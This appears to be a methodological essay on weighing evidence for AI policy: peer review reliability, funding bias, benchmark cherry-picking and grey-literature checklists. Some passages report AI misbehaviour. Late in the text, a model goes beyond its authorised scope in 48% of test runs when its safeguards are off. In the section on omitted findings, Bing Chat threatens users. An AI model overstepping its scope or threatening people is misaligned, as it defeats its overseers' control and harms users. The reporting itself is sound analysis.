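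GRADE lowers the rating of an old study for its age only if there is a reason to expect a different effect now. The transcripts from the laboratory trial provide one. The models often gave participants the wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. LLM users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but their requests were correct about as often. A model that gets the sequences right would remove that obstacle. Other obstacles might remain, since both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that they needed to see hands-on techniques demonstrated.

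The trial differs from the real threat in other ways too. Most participants were undergraduates, and they produced a modified virus of a type used in gene therapy as a stand-in for a dangerous one. Guyatt and colleagues consider such substitutes the most worrying kind of mismatch in outcomes. The companies' safety classifiers, which are meant to block dangerous requests, were also switched off, so the trial may overstate how much the same models would have helped an ordinary customer.

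The table applies GRADE to two questions that a policy paper might use the trial to answer, with 20 per 1,000 as the smallest important change.

| Question | Start | Imprecision | Indirectness | Certainty | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did mid-2025 models affect how many novices like these completed the core tasks? | High | Down two | None | Low | They may have made little or no difference |
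| Do current models help a novice attacker make a dangerous virus? | High | Down two | Down at least one | Very low | We are very uncertain |

The second rating needs an accompanying explanation. In the antibody case, laboratory tests showed which way the effect had moved. Here it has probably moved towards more help from the models, but "very uncertain" does not convey this, and a reader could find the rating reassuring.

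The trial would move from Tier 2 to Tier 1 in Farrag's scheme if a journal accepted it tomorrow. Both GRADE ratings would stay the same, because the confidence interval would be just as wide and the models just as old. Those two limitations matter more than publication status to a reader deciding how much to rely on the trial.

GRADE's designers built it for treatments that doctors can compare with an alternative, but much AI safety evidence consists of benchmark scores, incident reports and attempts to break a model's safeguards, often with no comparison group. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* notes that some epidemiologists also dispute the higher initial rating GRADE gives to randomised trials. Applying GRADE requires an understanding of confidence intervals and trial design, so it helps the lay reader for whom the forum author recommended peer review only if somebody else has already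 done the rating.

### How well reviewers separate good papers from bad

Bommasani (2025) writes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gives "some signal" about which evidence is rigorous or credible. The conference has twice measured how consistent its reviews are.

In 2014 the organisers sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them (26%). In 2021 they repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%. Beygelzimer and colleagues reported the later result in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). In both years, when one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time.

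Review committees agree more often than they would by chance. If two committees each accepted 50 of the same 200 papers at random, they would disagree on about 75. Real committees would disagree on roughly 50, accepting 25 in common and rejecting 125 in common. So when one committee rejects a paper, the other accepts it about one time in six, compared with one in four by chance. Rejections are much more repeatable than acceptances, because a second committee would repeat about five in six rejections but only about half of acceptances.

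This fits the forum author's claim that review mainly removes the worst papers. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, similarly concluded in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. However, citations measure influence rather than quality, and two committees can agree on a paper and both be wrong.

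The conference has also grown. Bommasani puts submissions for 2025 at more than 25,000, about fifteen times the number in 2014. With that many papers, reviewers can miss errors that anyone could check. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 invented references in roughly 50 papers that NeurIPS had accepted for 2025. GPTZero profits from such findings, but readers can easily test the claim by looking up the references. Government and consultancy reports have also contained invented references.

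Those papers were only about 1% of the roughly 4,800 that GPTZero scanned, and a paper with a false reference may still have a sound result. But the finding shows that a policy analyst who copies a reference from an accepted paper cannot assume that a reviewer looked it up.

Preprints can have worse flaws. In late 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a study of more than 1,000 scientists at an unnamed company. The paper reported that scientists who used an AI tool discovered 44% more new materials. Newspapers and researchers cited the result widely, and two prominent MIT economists praised it. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data or findings and asked arXiv to withdraw the paper.

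The student had submitted the paper to a leading economics journal, but the journal had not published it. Anyone who cited only peer-reviewed work would therefore have avoided it, which favours that rule. Reviewers might not have caught the problem, though, because they usually work from the manuscript and seldom question whether a dataset exists, and the two economists were as well qualified as any referee. A computer scientist read the paper after its release and took his concerns to them. This also supports the forum author's other claim, that criticism after publication is the real test. Waiting for a journal would have protected readers mainly by giving critics time to raise doubts.

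### One document in several venues

People usually judge what review a document has had by where it appeared, but this can be misleading. The British government published the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) on its own website in January 2025, and the same report is also on arXiv. A scheme that scores documents by their web address could treat one copy as an official publication and the other as an unreviewed preprint.

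The government's page now also carries a notice that the publication "was withdrawn", which here means that the report has moved to its own website. On a journal article, the same notice would normally mean that the editors or authors no longer stood behind it.

The report's review fits none of the usual labels. About 100 experts contributed to it, and a secretariat collected comments from civil society and industry. The chair and writers then decided which comments to act on. A journal editor can refuse to publish a paper, but nobody had that power over this report. However, it had far more expert readers than a conference paper gets. Farrag's Tier 1 covers only journals and conferences, so the report would fall into Tier 2 if the analyst found it on arXiv, and perhaps Tier 4 if the analyst found it on the government's site. An analyst can avoid this problem by recording who checked a document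 and what power they had to change or stop it.

### What would settle the question

The value of peer review to a reader depends on how often reviewers accept sound papers and how often they accept unsound ones. Suppose half of all submissions are sound, and reviewers accept 35% of those and 15% of the rest. Then 70% of accepted papers are sound, compared with 50% of unreviewed papers, and a reader in a hurry has good reason to prefer the accepted ones. If the two acceptance rates are instead 26% and 24%, only 52% of accepted papers are sound, and the ranking is hardly worth using. The NeurIPS experiments can't distinguish between these cases, because they measured whether committees agree with each other, not whether they are right.

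Replication could distinguish between them. For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Edward Raff tried to rebuild the methods of 255 papers without using the original code, and succeeded with 63.5%. That figure reflects one person's attempts at papers that had interested him, all of which predate the current generation of language models, so it may not hold for the AI research that policy papers cite today.

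A better test would compare reviewed and unreviewed papers on similar topics, with replicators who don't know which is which. The papers that went to two committees at NeurIPS would make a good sample, because researchers could compare those that both committees accepted with those that both rejected. To distinguish a replication rate of 75% from one of 60% at the usual error rates, they would need about 150 papers in each group. For studies of commercial models, they would also need the versions used in the original research, which companies often retire within a year or two of release.

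## Judging sources by who produced and paid for them

Peer review and GRADE both assess finished studies, after someone has decided what to test, how to score it and whether to publish. Analysts who put independence first look at who made those decisions and what they stood to gain. They argue that a company with a product to sell can mislead readers without writing anything false, so a referee who checks every sentence may find nothing to correct.

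### How accurate figures can mislead

A developer can try several versions of a test and report the best result. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare passages by meaning. Their scores depend on the instruction, or prompt, that comes with the text. The researchers tried a range of plausible prompts and found that, for most models, the published score was above that model's median score across those prompts. They call this "prompt hacking" but say it need not be deliberate, since a developer may just report the prompt that worked best during development.

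A developer that tries several prompt wordings and reports only the best score can gain enough to change a ranking. Suppose scores across wordings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten wordings will then score about 3 points above the average, so an equally good rival tested with only one wording will, on average, look about 3 points worse.

Companies also choose what to compare their models with. *The novelty exposed* (2026) covers 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. In 22 of the reports, the developers copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports, whose test conditions may have differed. They reran the other models under one set-up in only eight reports.

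Companies also choose which findings to leave out. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a search assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023 and that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on the incident. Such omissions can make the published evidence misleading. If a company runs 100 tests, half of which go well, and publishes 90% of the good results but only 20% of the bad ones, readers will see 45 good results and ten bad ones. They will conclude that 82% of the tests went well.

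*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on language-processing software, notes that a company can gain by wording some results with more certainty than they warrant and others with less.

### Evidence from medicine and tobacco

Medical researchers have measured how much a sponsor's stake affects results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The result for harmful side effects was inconclusive (0.64 to 2.93).

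Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how researchers had randomised patients, followed them up or selected outcomes to report, and the sponsored studies were more often properly blinded. They therefore concluded that standard risk-of-bias checklists cannot explain the gap. GRADE relies on judgements of this kind when it rates risk of bias, so an analyst who looked only at study design could easily give both groups the same rating. However, the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often, which a reader can check by comparing the two.

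Readers can't tell from the ratio of 1.27 how far to discount a sponsored study. Suppose half of all drugs work, and independent studies give a favourable result for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. Half of the independent studies are then favourable, and 80% of those are right. With a ratio of 1.27, 63.5% of sponsored studies are favourable. If the extra favourable results all concern drugs that don't work, only 63% of the favourable sponsored results are right, and readers should trust them less than independent ones.

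But companies may also sponsor studies mainly of drugs that already look promising. If this fully explains why sponsored studies report favourable results more often, 72.5% of the drugs in sponsored studies work, 91% of the favourable results from those studies are right, and readers should trust them more than favourable results from independent studies. Lundh and colleagues think bias is the more likely explanation. The best way to distinguish bias from the choice of promising drugs is to compare sponsored and independent studies of the same drug.

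The degree of company control may also matter. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 trials with at least some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. All were among the most cited trials, a selection that may favour positive results, and the comparison excludes trials without industry funding.

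Reviews of research resemble policy papers more closely than drug trials do, because reviewers, like policy analysts, select and weigh other people's studies. In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995. Of these, 39 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and 29 of those were by authors with ties to the tobacco industry. After adjusting for each article's quality, peer review status, topic and year, Barnes and Bero found that the odds of this conclusion were 88.4 times as high for authors with such ties. The confidence interval is very wide, from 16.4 to 476.5, but even its lower end is a very large effect.

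None of the other factors, including peer review, was significantly associated with the conclusion. This is a serious problem for anyone who ranks sources by review status alone. An analyst in 1995 who kept only peer-reviewed articles would still have needed to know who had paid their authors.

*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, a smaller study of reviews on artificial sweeteners and body weight, found a similar pattern. Three of four reviews with sweetener-industry sponsors had favourable results, compared with one of 23 without. Most reviews in both groups had a high risk of bias, so a reader could not have detected this difference from quality ratings. The size of the difference is very uncertain because only four reviews had industry sponsors.

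Funding disclosures are of limited help because they may not show how much the funder influenced the work. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes how executives at the tobacco company Philip Morris commissioned a review of the link between smoke and infant deaths. The author first concluded that secondhand smoke was an independent risk factor. After the executives intervened, he wrote that its role was "less well established". He disclosed the funding but not how far the company had shaped the text. Other medical papers had cited the review at least 19 times by 2004.

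Company funding doesn't always inflate results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combines 49 animal studies of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, and finds that those without company sponsorship reported larger benefits. This may be because a company deciding whether to pay for human trials loses money if its animal results are too optimistic, while an academic may need a striking result to get published. Even so, 18 of 19 company-sponsored studies had conclusions that favoured the drug, against 21 of 28 others. A producer's incentives depend on its position at the time, so an analyst has to work out the likely direction of the bias in each case.

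### Funding and results in AI research

A search found no similar comparison of company-funded and independent AI research in general. The nearest tests concern medical products. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* pools studies of software that looks for broken bones in medical images. In the four industry-funded studies, the software found 94% of fractures, compared with 89% in 11 studies without industry funding. But it correctly cleared only 86% of patients without a fracture, compared with 90% in the other studies. The confidence intervals overlap on both measures.

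In 1,000 patients of whom 200 have a fracture, the software in the funded studies would find 188 fractures (94%) and raise 112 false alarms, while the software in the other studies would find 178 (89%) and raise 80 false alarms. The software in the funded studies reported fractures more often but was no more accurate overall. A manufacturer could still advertise the 94% and report the false alarms only in a table, though the data cannot show whether any did.

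*Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence*, a review of software for diagnosing strokes, found that the most favourable claims about one newer use often came from manufacturers' own briefs and pilot studies. Independent comparisons of competing products found broadly similar performance. Funding could explain the favourable claims, but so could the design of early pilot studies, which tend to be small and to use carefully chosen data, whoever funds them.

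Checking only for direct funding can miss most of the ties between studies and manufacturers. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 131 studies of 36 products that analyse images of the eye. Only 50 of the studies were independent of the manufacturer. Of the other 81, manufacturers had directly funded 14, while 80 had co-authors affiliated with the manufacturer. An analyst who didn't check authors' employers would have missed 67 of the 81.

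Elsewhere in AI, the evidence concerns what companies study more than what they conclude. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six universities. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on the stages before a product's release, such as testing, while attention to problems after release, such as biased output, declined. Even if all the companies' papers were correct, an analyst who relied on them would know too little about what happens once people use the products.

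Reference lists may not correct the imbalance. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, reports that industry-funded papers mostly cite other industry-funded papers. Analysts often find sources by following references, so one who starts from an industry-funded paper will tend to collect more industry-funded papers. Gnewuch puts the industry-funded share of AI research at less than 2% in 2015 and more than 11% in 2020.

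However, other factors sometimes influence researchers' choices more than funding does. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) examines which AI models scientists use and build on. Papers with public funding were about six percentage points more likely to use such models. But funding source explained less than one percentage point of the variation, far less than the year or the field did. Outside computer science, industry involvement had no clear association with use.

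Papers may not disclose their ties to industry, as the neighbouring field of social media research shows. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that half of the field's research in top journals has ties to industry that could have been disclosed, such as earlier funding or employment, and that most of these ties go undisclosed. Undisclosed ties are also common among the papers' reviewers and editors. Research with industry ties gets more attention from policymakers and tends to focus less on the effects of the platforms' large-scale features.

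Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compare technology companies' role in AI research with tobacco companies' role in health research. They ask readers to imagine a health conference where tobacco companies fund many of the speakers and much of the event. The comparison shows that AI companies have similar opportunities to influence research, but it doesn't measure whether they have changed any results. The odds ratio of 88 from the passive smoking reviews also can't be applied to AI research.

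*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested more directly whether companies inflate their models' benchmark scores by training for particular tests or reporting results selectively. It estimated models' general ability twice, once from nine benchmarks that companies had optimised their models for and once from ten that they had not. Either practice should make the companies' models look better on the first set, but the paper found no statistically significant evidence of this. With so few benchmarks, it could have missed a moderate effect. It also could not have detected a company picking the best prompt on every test, because that would have raised both estimates equally. Still, the result counts against the view that impressive scores are mostly a product of training for the test.

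### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. A model saturates a benchmark when it scores so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate good models from better ones.

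The 99.9% result is real, and an outside organisation obtained it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize, which created the benchmark, ran the model with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it the task and controls what it can remember between steps. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI that keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long conversations.

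| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's headline figure is the highest of the 12. Choosing the best effort setting made little difference, because all six scores in the right-hand column are within about three points of each other. The choice of harness raised the best score by 37 points. "Saturates" is accurate only when the model has OpenAI's features, not under the conditions ARC Prize uses to compare companies.

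*OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, reports that many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness. TNW admits that it made the same mistake in its own coverage.

OpenAI had already published a reason to doubt the popular comparison. Its July post, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), reported that Sol's scores tripled when it could keep its reasoning and compress its conversations. If the same tripling applied to the 7.8%, Sol would score about 23%. Astra's lead would then be about 77 points with OpenAI's features and 55 without them, compared with the 92 points in the headlines. Any of these would be a very large improvement.

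TNW's headline also overstates the harness's role. If the harness alone had produced the 99.9%, the same features should have done much more than triple Sol's score. The model and the harness produced the result together. TNW acknowledges in the article that any developer who uses OpenAI's service can turn the features on.

Which score to use depends on the decision. A business that will use Astra through OpenAI's service, with these features switched on, has good reason to use the 99.9% score. A regulator who wants to compare models from several companies needs the 62.7% score. ARC Prize plans to report both kinds of result, with labels. It also says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

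Other numbers in OpenAI's launch post changed after publication. According to TNW, citing a Fortune investigation, the listed rate of invented answers for Astra went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The listed score for Fable 5.1, a rival model from Anthropic, on a difficult mathematics test fell from 87.8% to 78% and later rose to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version and the run.

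TNW's own list doesn't support its conclusion that the changes mostly favoured Astra, since three of the five changes it describes raised scores for Sol or for Anthropic's models. OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 score is a better example of selection. The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, which matches the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort. The later figure of 99.9% matches the run at high effort. OpenAI appears to have replaced the result from its top setting with the best result from any setting. The change adds only 1.3 points, but it is the same practice as choosing the best of several prompts.

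### What only developers can report

An analyst who refused to use developer reports would avoid some misleading figures but lose most of what anyone outside the companies can learn about how people use AI products and what goes wrong. Strauss and colleagues found large gaps in research on AI in healthcare and finance, and on persuasive or addictive features. They recommend giving outside researchers more access to data from products in use. Until companies allow that, the developer's account is the only one available on many questions.

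Developers also understand their systems better than outsiders do. OpenAI had an obvious interest in arguing that the ARC-AGI-3 test set-up held its model back, but it had a reasonable point. A model that loses its reasoning after each move is at a disadvantage, and paying customers can use features that avoid this. By September, ARC Prize was publishing results with the same kind of features alongside its standard results. OpenAI's interest was a good reason to check its argument, and the check supported part of it.

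Whether an unflattering disclosure goes against a company's interest depends on what the company is selling. This matters because people tend to trust a company more when it reports something it had a reason to keep quiet. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI reported a test of whether a model would exceed its authorised scope when a task was difficult or impossible. Sol, a model already on sale, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards. OpenAI published that figure beside Astra's result of 0%, so the disclosure about Sol also made the new model look better.

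Readers also need the number of trials to interpret the 0%. If a model behaves well in all of 30 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. After 1,000 trials without a failure, that limit falls to about 0.3%. Developers' reports sometimes omit the number of trials. TNW quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who looked in Astra's system card for details of OpenAI's internal test for invented answers and found that the card "doesn't even include the number of test items".

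A developer's report is strongest as evidence for facts that only the company can observe and that it describes in enough detail to check later. It is weakest as evidence of how the company ranks against competitors, because the company controls the comparison and benefits directly from a good result.

### Figures aimed at businesses

The sources that business readers see most often come from firms with something to sell. Farrag's review, which sorted research on AI coding tools into tiers, also lists the commercial interests behind several well-known findings. GitHub funded controlled studies of Copilot, its own coding assistant. McKinsey estimated how much AI raises productivity and sells advice on adopting it. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, surveys programmers about AI tools that directly affect its business.

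Farrag considers GitHub's studies rigorous but still asks readers to weight vendor-funded findings "accordingly", without saying by how much. A manager can reasonably treat a careful vendor study as evidence that the tool can help under the conditions tested, but then has to check whether the programmers, tasks and measure of success resemble those in their own firm. Independent studies need the same check. For example, the METR trial found that AI tools slowed down 16 experienced programmers, but that is weak evidence about beginners.

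Pessimistic figures deserve as much scrutiny as optimistic ones. In August 2025, NANDA, a project at MIT, published a report that became known for the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) presents the figure as a finding that introducing language models produced no return on investment in 95% of cases. The paper tries to explain why models do well on benchmarks but badly in practice, so its researchers needed evidence of the poor results in practice, and they used the 95% figure. People who need a figure for their argument are poorly placed to check it, regardless of who funds them.

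"Failed" and "produced no return" also mean different things. A pilot can show no return because it lost money, broke even, or wasn't measured for returns before the study ended. The uncertainty also depends on the number of pilots. If the figure came from 19 pilots out of 20, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 75% to nearly 100%, and with 285 out of 300 it would run from about 92% to 97%. Neither interval accounts for whether firms with disappointing pilots were more or less willing to talk. A manager who reads only the percentage can't tell whether it applies to a small chatbot trial or a system that took a year to install.

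### Advocacy groups, charities and academics

Most funding-effect studies can't show whether charities and advocacy groups are unbiased, because they compare industry-funded work with all other work. The Cochrane review, for instance, compares studies sponsored by companies with studies sponsored by anyone else. If an advocacy group exaggerated a risk, its work would still fall in the "independent" group.

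Nonprofits can also have a stake in what research finds. A group that raises money by warning about AI may lose donors if a risk turns out to be small. A foundation that funds research on catastrophic risks decides which questions get money, much as a company does, and researchers who hope for another grant know what it cares about. If five organisations depend on the same foundation, an analyst who cites all five should not count them as five independent judgements.

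Sources can have interests other than money. Organisations of every type, including universities, cited their own work when they commented on US AI rules. Academics build careers on positions they have defended in public, and a result that contradicts one can be as unwelcome to them as a poor test score is to a company.

An analyst who asks the same questions about every side's sources may get different answers for each side. Tran and colleagues describe a study of comments on US tobacco rules, in which Hemmerich and others found that opponents of the rules relied more than supporters did on sources that had conflicts of interest or had not passed peer review. An analyst who assumed that both sides were equally compromised would have been wrong.

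A source's financial interests matter most when it takes a position on rules that could affect them. In a dispute among AI researchers, Casper and colleagues examined a 2024 article that called for AI policy to rest on scientific evidence, and for a high standard of proof for the risks used to justify far-reaching policies. They report that five of its 17 authors, including a vice-president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies, had for-profit affiliations that the article did not disclose. Future AI rules could affect all of those businesses.

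That is a fair complaint about disclosure and a reason to look carefully at which evidence the article selects. It does not refute the argument about standards of proof, which readers can assess for themselves. Casper and colleagues also have a position, since they propose 15 regulatory goals. Their views hardly affect the credibility of their list of affiliations, because anyone can check it, but their choice of historical examples is harder to check. They cite tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, where the warnings all proved right, and a reader would also need to know how often similar warnings proved wrong.

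Independence matters most where readers have to take the producer's word for something, such as an unpublished dataset, a private test or the selection of studies in a review. It matters much less for an argument set out in full.

### What outside evaluators add

Independent testers reduce the need to rely on a developer's own claims. ARC Prize published the 62.7% score on ARC-AGI-3, which OpenAI had no reason to advertise, along with full results for every setting. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis, another organisation that tests models, gave Astra the same score as its predecessor on its general index at launch. That comparison was soon out of date, because Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index the next day with harder tasks and more private tests, but it still gave readers a result on tasks that OpenAI hadn't chosen.

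Only eight of the 40 reports in *The novelty exposed* include any third-party evaluation, even though all 40 concern open-weight models, which outsiders can test without the developer's permission. With a closed model, outsiders need the company's help to do anything that customers can't. For example, the trial of AI help in the laboratory used models with the safety classifiers switched off, which only the companies could arrange.

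This dependence can affect even a careful evaluator. ARC Prize must have had early access to OpenAI's Astra, because it published its results on the day the model launched. An evaluator that wants early access to the next model has a reason to avoid offending the company. ARC Prize still printed the lower score and declined to endorse a claim of AGI, which suggests that any pressure did not sway it.

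Evaluators may also be unable to see part of what they test. The Provider Adapter harness preserves a record of Astra's reasoning, but ARC Prize notes that its own staff cannot read it. They can confirm that Astra solved the games but cannot inspect everything it carried from one move to the next. Few universities could afford to repeat the 12 runs in the table, which cost about $358,500 in total. ARC Prize does not state in its post who paid for them.

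Companies can also use an evaluator's reputation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who calls the model "the best model we’ve ever tested". The quotation is consistent with ARC Prize's own view that Astra is a major advance, but an analyst who wants the organisation's judgement should read its post, which includes the praise along with both scores and the statement about AGI.

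Independent evaluators can also disagree with each other. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) compiles 5,079 published results for 401 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. For 383 of the models, every result came from a third party, which is about as independent as evidence on AI gets. Yet one outside organisation reported a score of 20.9% for Meta's Llama 3.2, and another reported 61.8%.

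Neither organisation was selling the model, so bias is an unlikely explanation. They may have used different prompts or settings. Meta also released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and the two may have tested different ones under the same name. A reader can't tell without knowing how each organisation ran the test, and 4,975 of the 5,079 results (98%) lack at least one of the basic details needed to repeat the test.

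## Admitting any source that meets stated criteria

People who hold the third view of source criteria would admit preprints, system cards and blog posts on the same terms as journal articles, regardless of who produced them. They would score each source on published criteria and let readers change any score they disagree with.

The main argument for admitting any source that meets stated criteria is speed. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, point out that AI researchers often publish rigorous work outside peer review to have an effect sooner, and that private companies hold much of the newest data. Traditional scientific assessments can be slow. A report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, typically takes five to seven years.

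On some subjects, a rule that admitted only peer-reviewed work would leave very little to study. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Grey Literature Review of AI-Native Applications*, studied software with generative AI at its core. They judged academic research on it too sparse for an ordinary review, so they searched Google, Bing and the code-sharing site GitHub and kept 106 items of grey literature, more than 60% of them from the documentation of open-source projects.

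Leaving a source out also gives it a weight of zero, which is rarely the best weight statistically. Suppose a reviewed study and a preprint estimate the same percentage, with standard errors of 10 and 20 points. The usual method weights each estimate by the inverse of its squared standard error, so the study gets 80% of the weight and the preprint 20%. The combined estimate has a standard error of about 8.9 points, down from 10 for the study alone. If the preprint is also biased, combining the two still helps on average unless the bias is more than about 22 points. An analyst therefore needs a fairly strong reason to exclude the preprint, though a serious conflict of interest might be one.

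Pouget and colleagues add the condition that analysts who can't fully rely on peer review must vet their sources rigorously themselves. So the case for this view depends on how well the vetting works.

### The International AI Safety Report

The most prominent assessment to admit unreviewed work on AI risk is the International AI Safety Report, which followed the interim report of 2024. In the introduction to the first full edition, its chair, Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, repeats the promise to cite only high-quality sources and lists six indicators of quality:

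- The work makes an original contribution that advances the field.
- It engages comprehensively with the existing literature and interprets it accurately.
- It discusses possible objections in good faith.
- It describes its methods clearly and discusses the choice of methods critically.
- It highlights the limitations of those methods.
- It has been influential in the scientific community.

This is much more informative than the phrase "high-quality", but the indicators have no weights and no minimum. The reference list also doesn't show how well any source met them. None of the six indicators covers who funded the work. The last indicator conflicts with the reason for admitting unreviewed research, because a preprint from last month has had little time to influence anyone.

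The indicators apply to whole documents, but a document can be good enough for one claim and too weak for another. Many of the company reports in the reference list support only the claim that a certain model exists. A company's web page is adequate evidence for that, but poor evidence that the model is safe.

The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes the review process in more detail. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior advisers, and to representatives of industry and civil society. As in the first edition, the writers decide which comments to act on. This edition's introduction describes where the evidence is strong, as for harms from AI-generated media, and where it rests on modelling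 exercises, laboratory studies and theory, but it does not list quality indicators.

The writers therefore decide which sources are good enough and which weaknesses to mention. Another team following the same policy could produce a quite different reference list. The British government claims on its page for *International AI Safety Report 2025* that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". More exactly, companies could comment but had no vote.

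Both editions mark industry sources with an asterisk so that readers can decide how much weight to give them. The 2025 rule covers anything published by a for-profit AI company, and preprints where at least half of the authors work for one. The 2026 rule applies the authorship test to all papers and raises the threshold to more than half. But the 2026 list has no asterisk beside the paper on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules. Nearly all of that paper's authors worked for Google DeepMind or its sister company Isomorphic Labs. The list also has no asterisk beside *Attention Is All You Need*, in which Google researchers introduced the design behind most language models. The first paper appeared in a journal and the second at a conference, so whoever added the asterisks may still have been using the 2025 rule. A reader who relies on the 2026 definition will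 assume both papers are independent of industry.

Even a policy that admits new work needs a cut-off date. The first edition covers evidence published before 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model, including a breakthrough on a reasoning test that Bengio had until recently thought was out of reach. Before publication in January, he added a note in which he named OpenAI as the source, called the results early, and warned that there was no public information about what the model could do in the real world. This is a good example of how to use an unreviewed company claim. The chapters stayed as they were, and Bengio asked readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since they were written.

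The second edition of the International AI Safety Report has a cutoff at the beginning of December 2025 and came out in February 2026. Between the two editions, the team published two shorter Key Updates, in October and November 2025, because the field was moving too fast for one annual report, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

### A checklist for grey literature

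Software engineers have a more explicit method. Garousi and colleagues, whose work was also the model for Farrag's four tiers, set out a checklist in *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews* (2017). A multivocal review is one that combines academic papers with grey literature. The checklist has 20 questions, each worth up to one point:

1. Producer (four questions): is the publishing organisation reputable, does the author work for a reputable organisation, has the author published on the subject before, and does the author have expertise in it?
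2. Method (six): does the source have a clear aim, a stated method, authoritative references, stated limits, a specific question and a particular population or case?
3. Objectivity (four): is it balanced, is it more than opinion, is it free of vested interests, and do the data support the conclusions?
4. Date (one): is there one?
5. Links to other sources (one): does it discuss the main related work?
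6. Novelty (two): does it add something, and does it strengthen or refute a current position?
7. Impact (one): how often have people cited, shared or commented on it?
8. Outlet (one): books, theses, government reports and white papers get 1, news articles and videos 0.5, and blogs and tweets 0.

The analyst adds up the points and keeps sources that pass a threshold. Garousi and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10. They tried the checklist on five sources about automated software testing, and all five passed. A white paper scored 19, another from a consultancy 16, a YouTube video 15.5, a blog post 13 and an undergraduate thesis 12.

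Some of these scores are doubtful. The consultancy's paper got the full point for being free of vested interests, with no explanation of why a firm that advises on testing has none. The web address of the top-scoring "white paper" suggests that it is a slide presentation. That would lower its score by half a point under the checklist, and by a whole point under the worked example, which puts presentations in a lower tier. For all five sources, the question about references also got the same answer as the question about related work, so the checklist may count the same quality twice.

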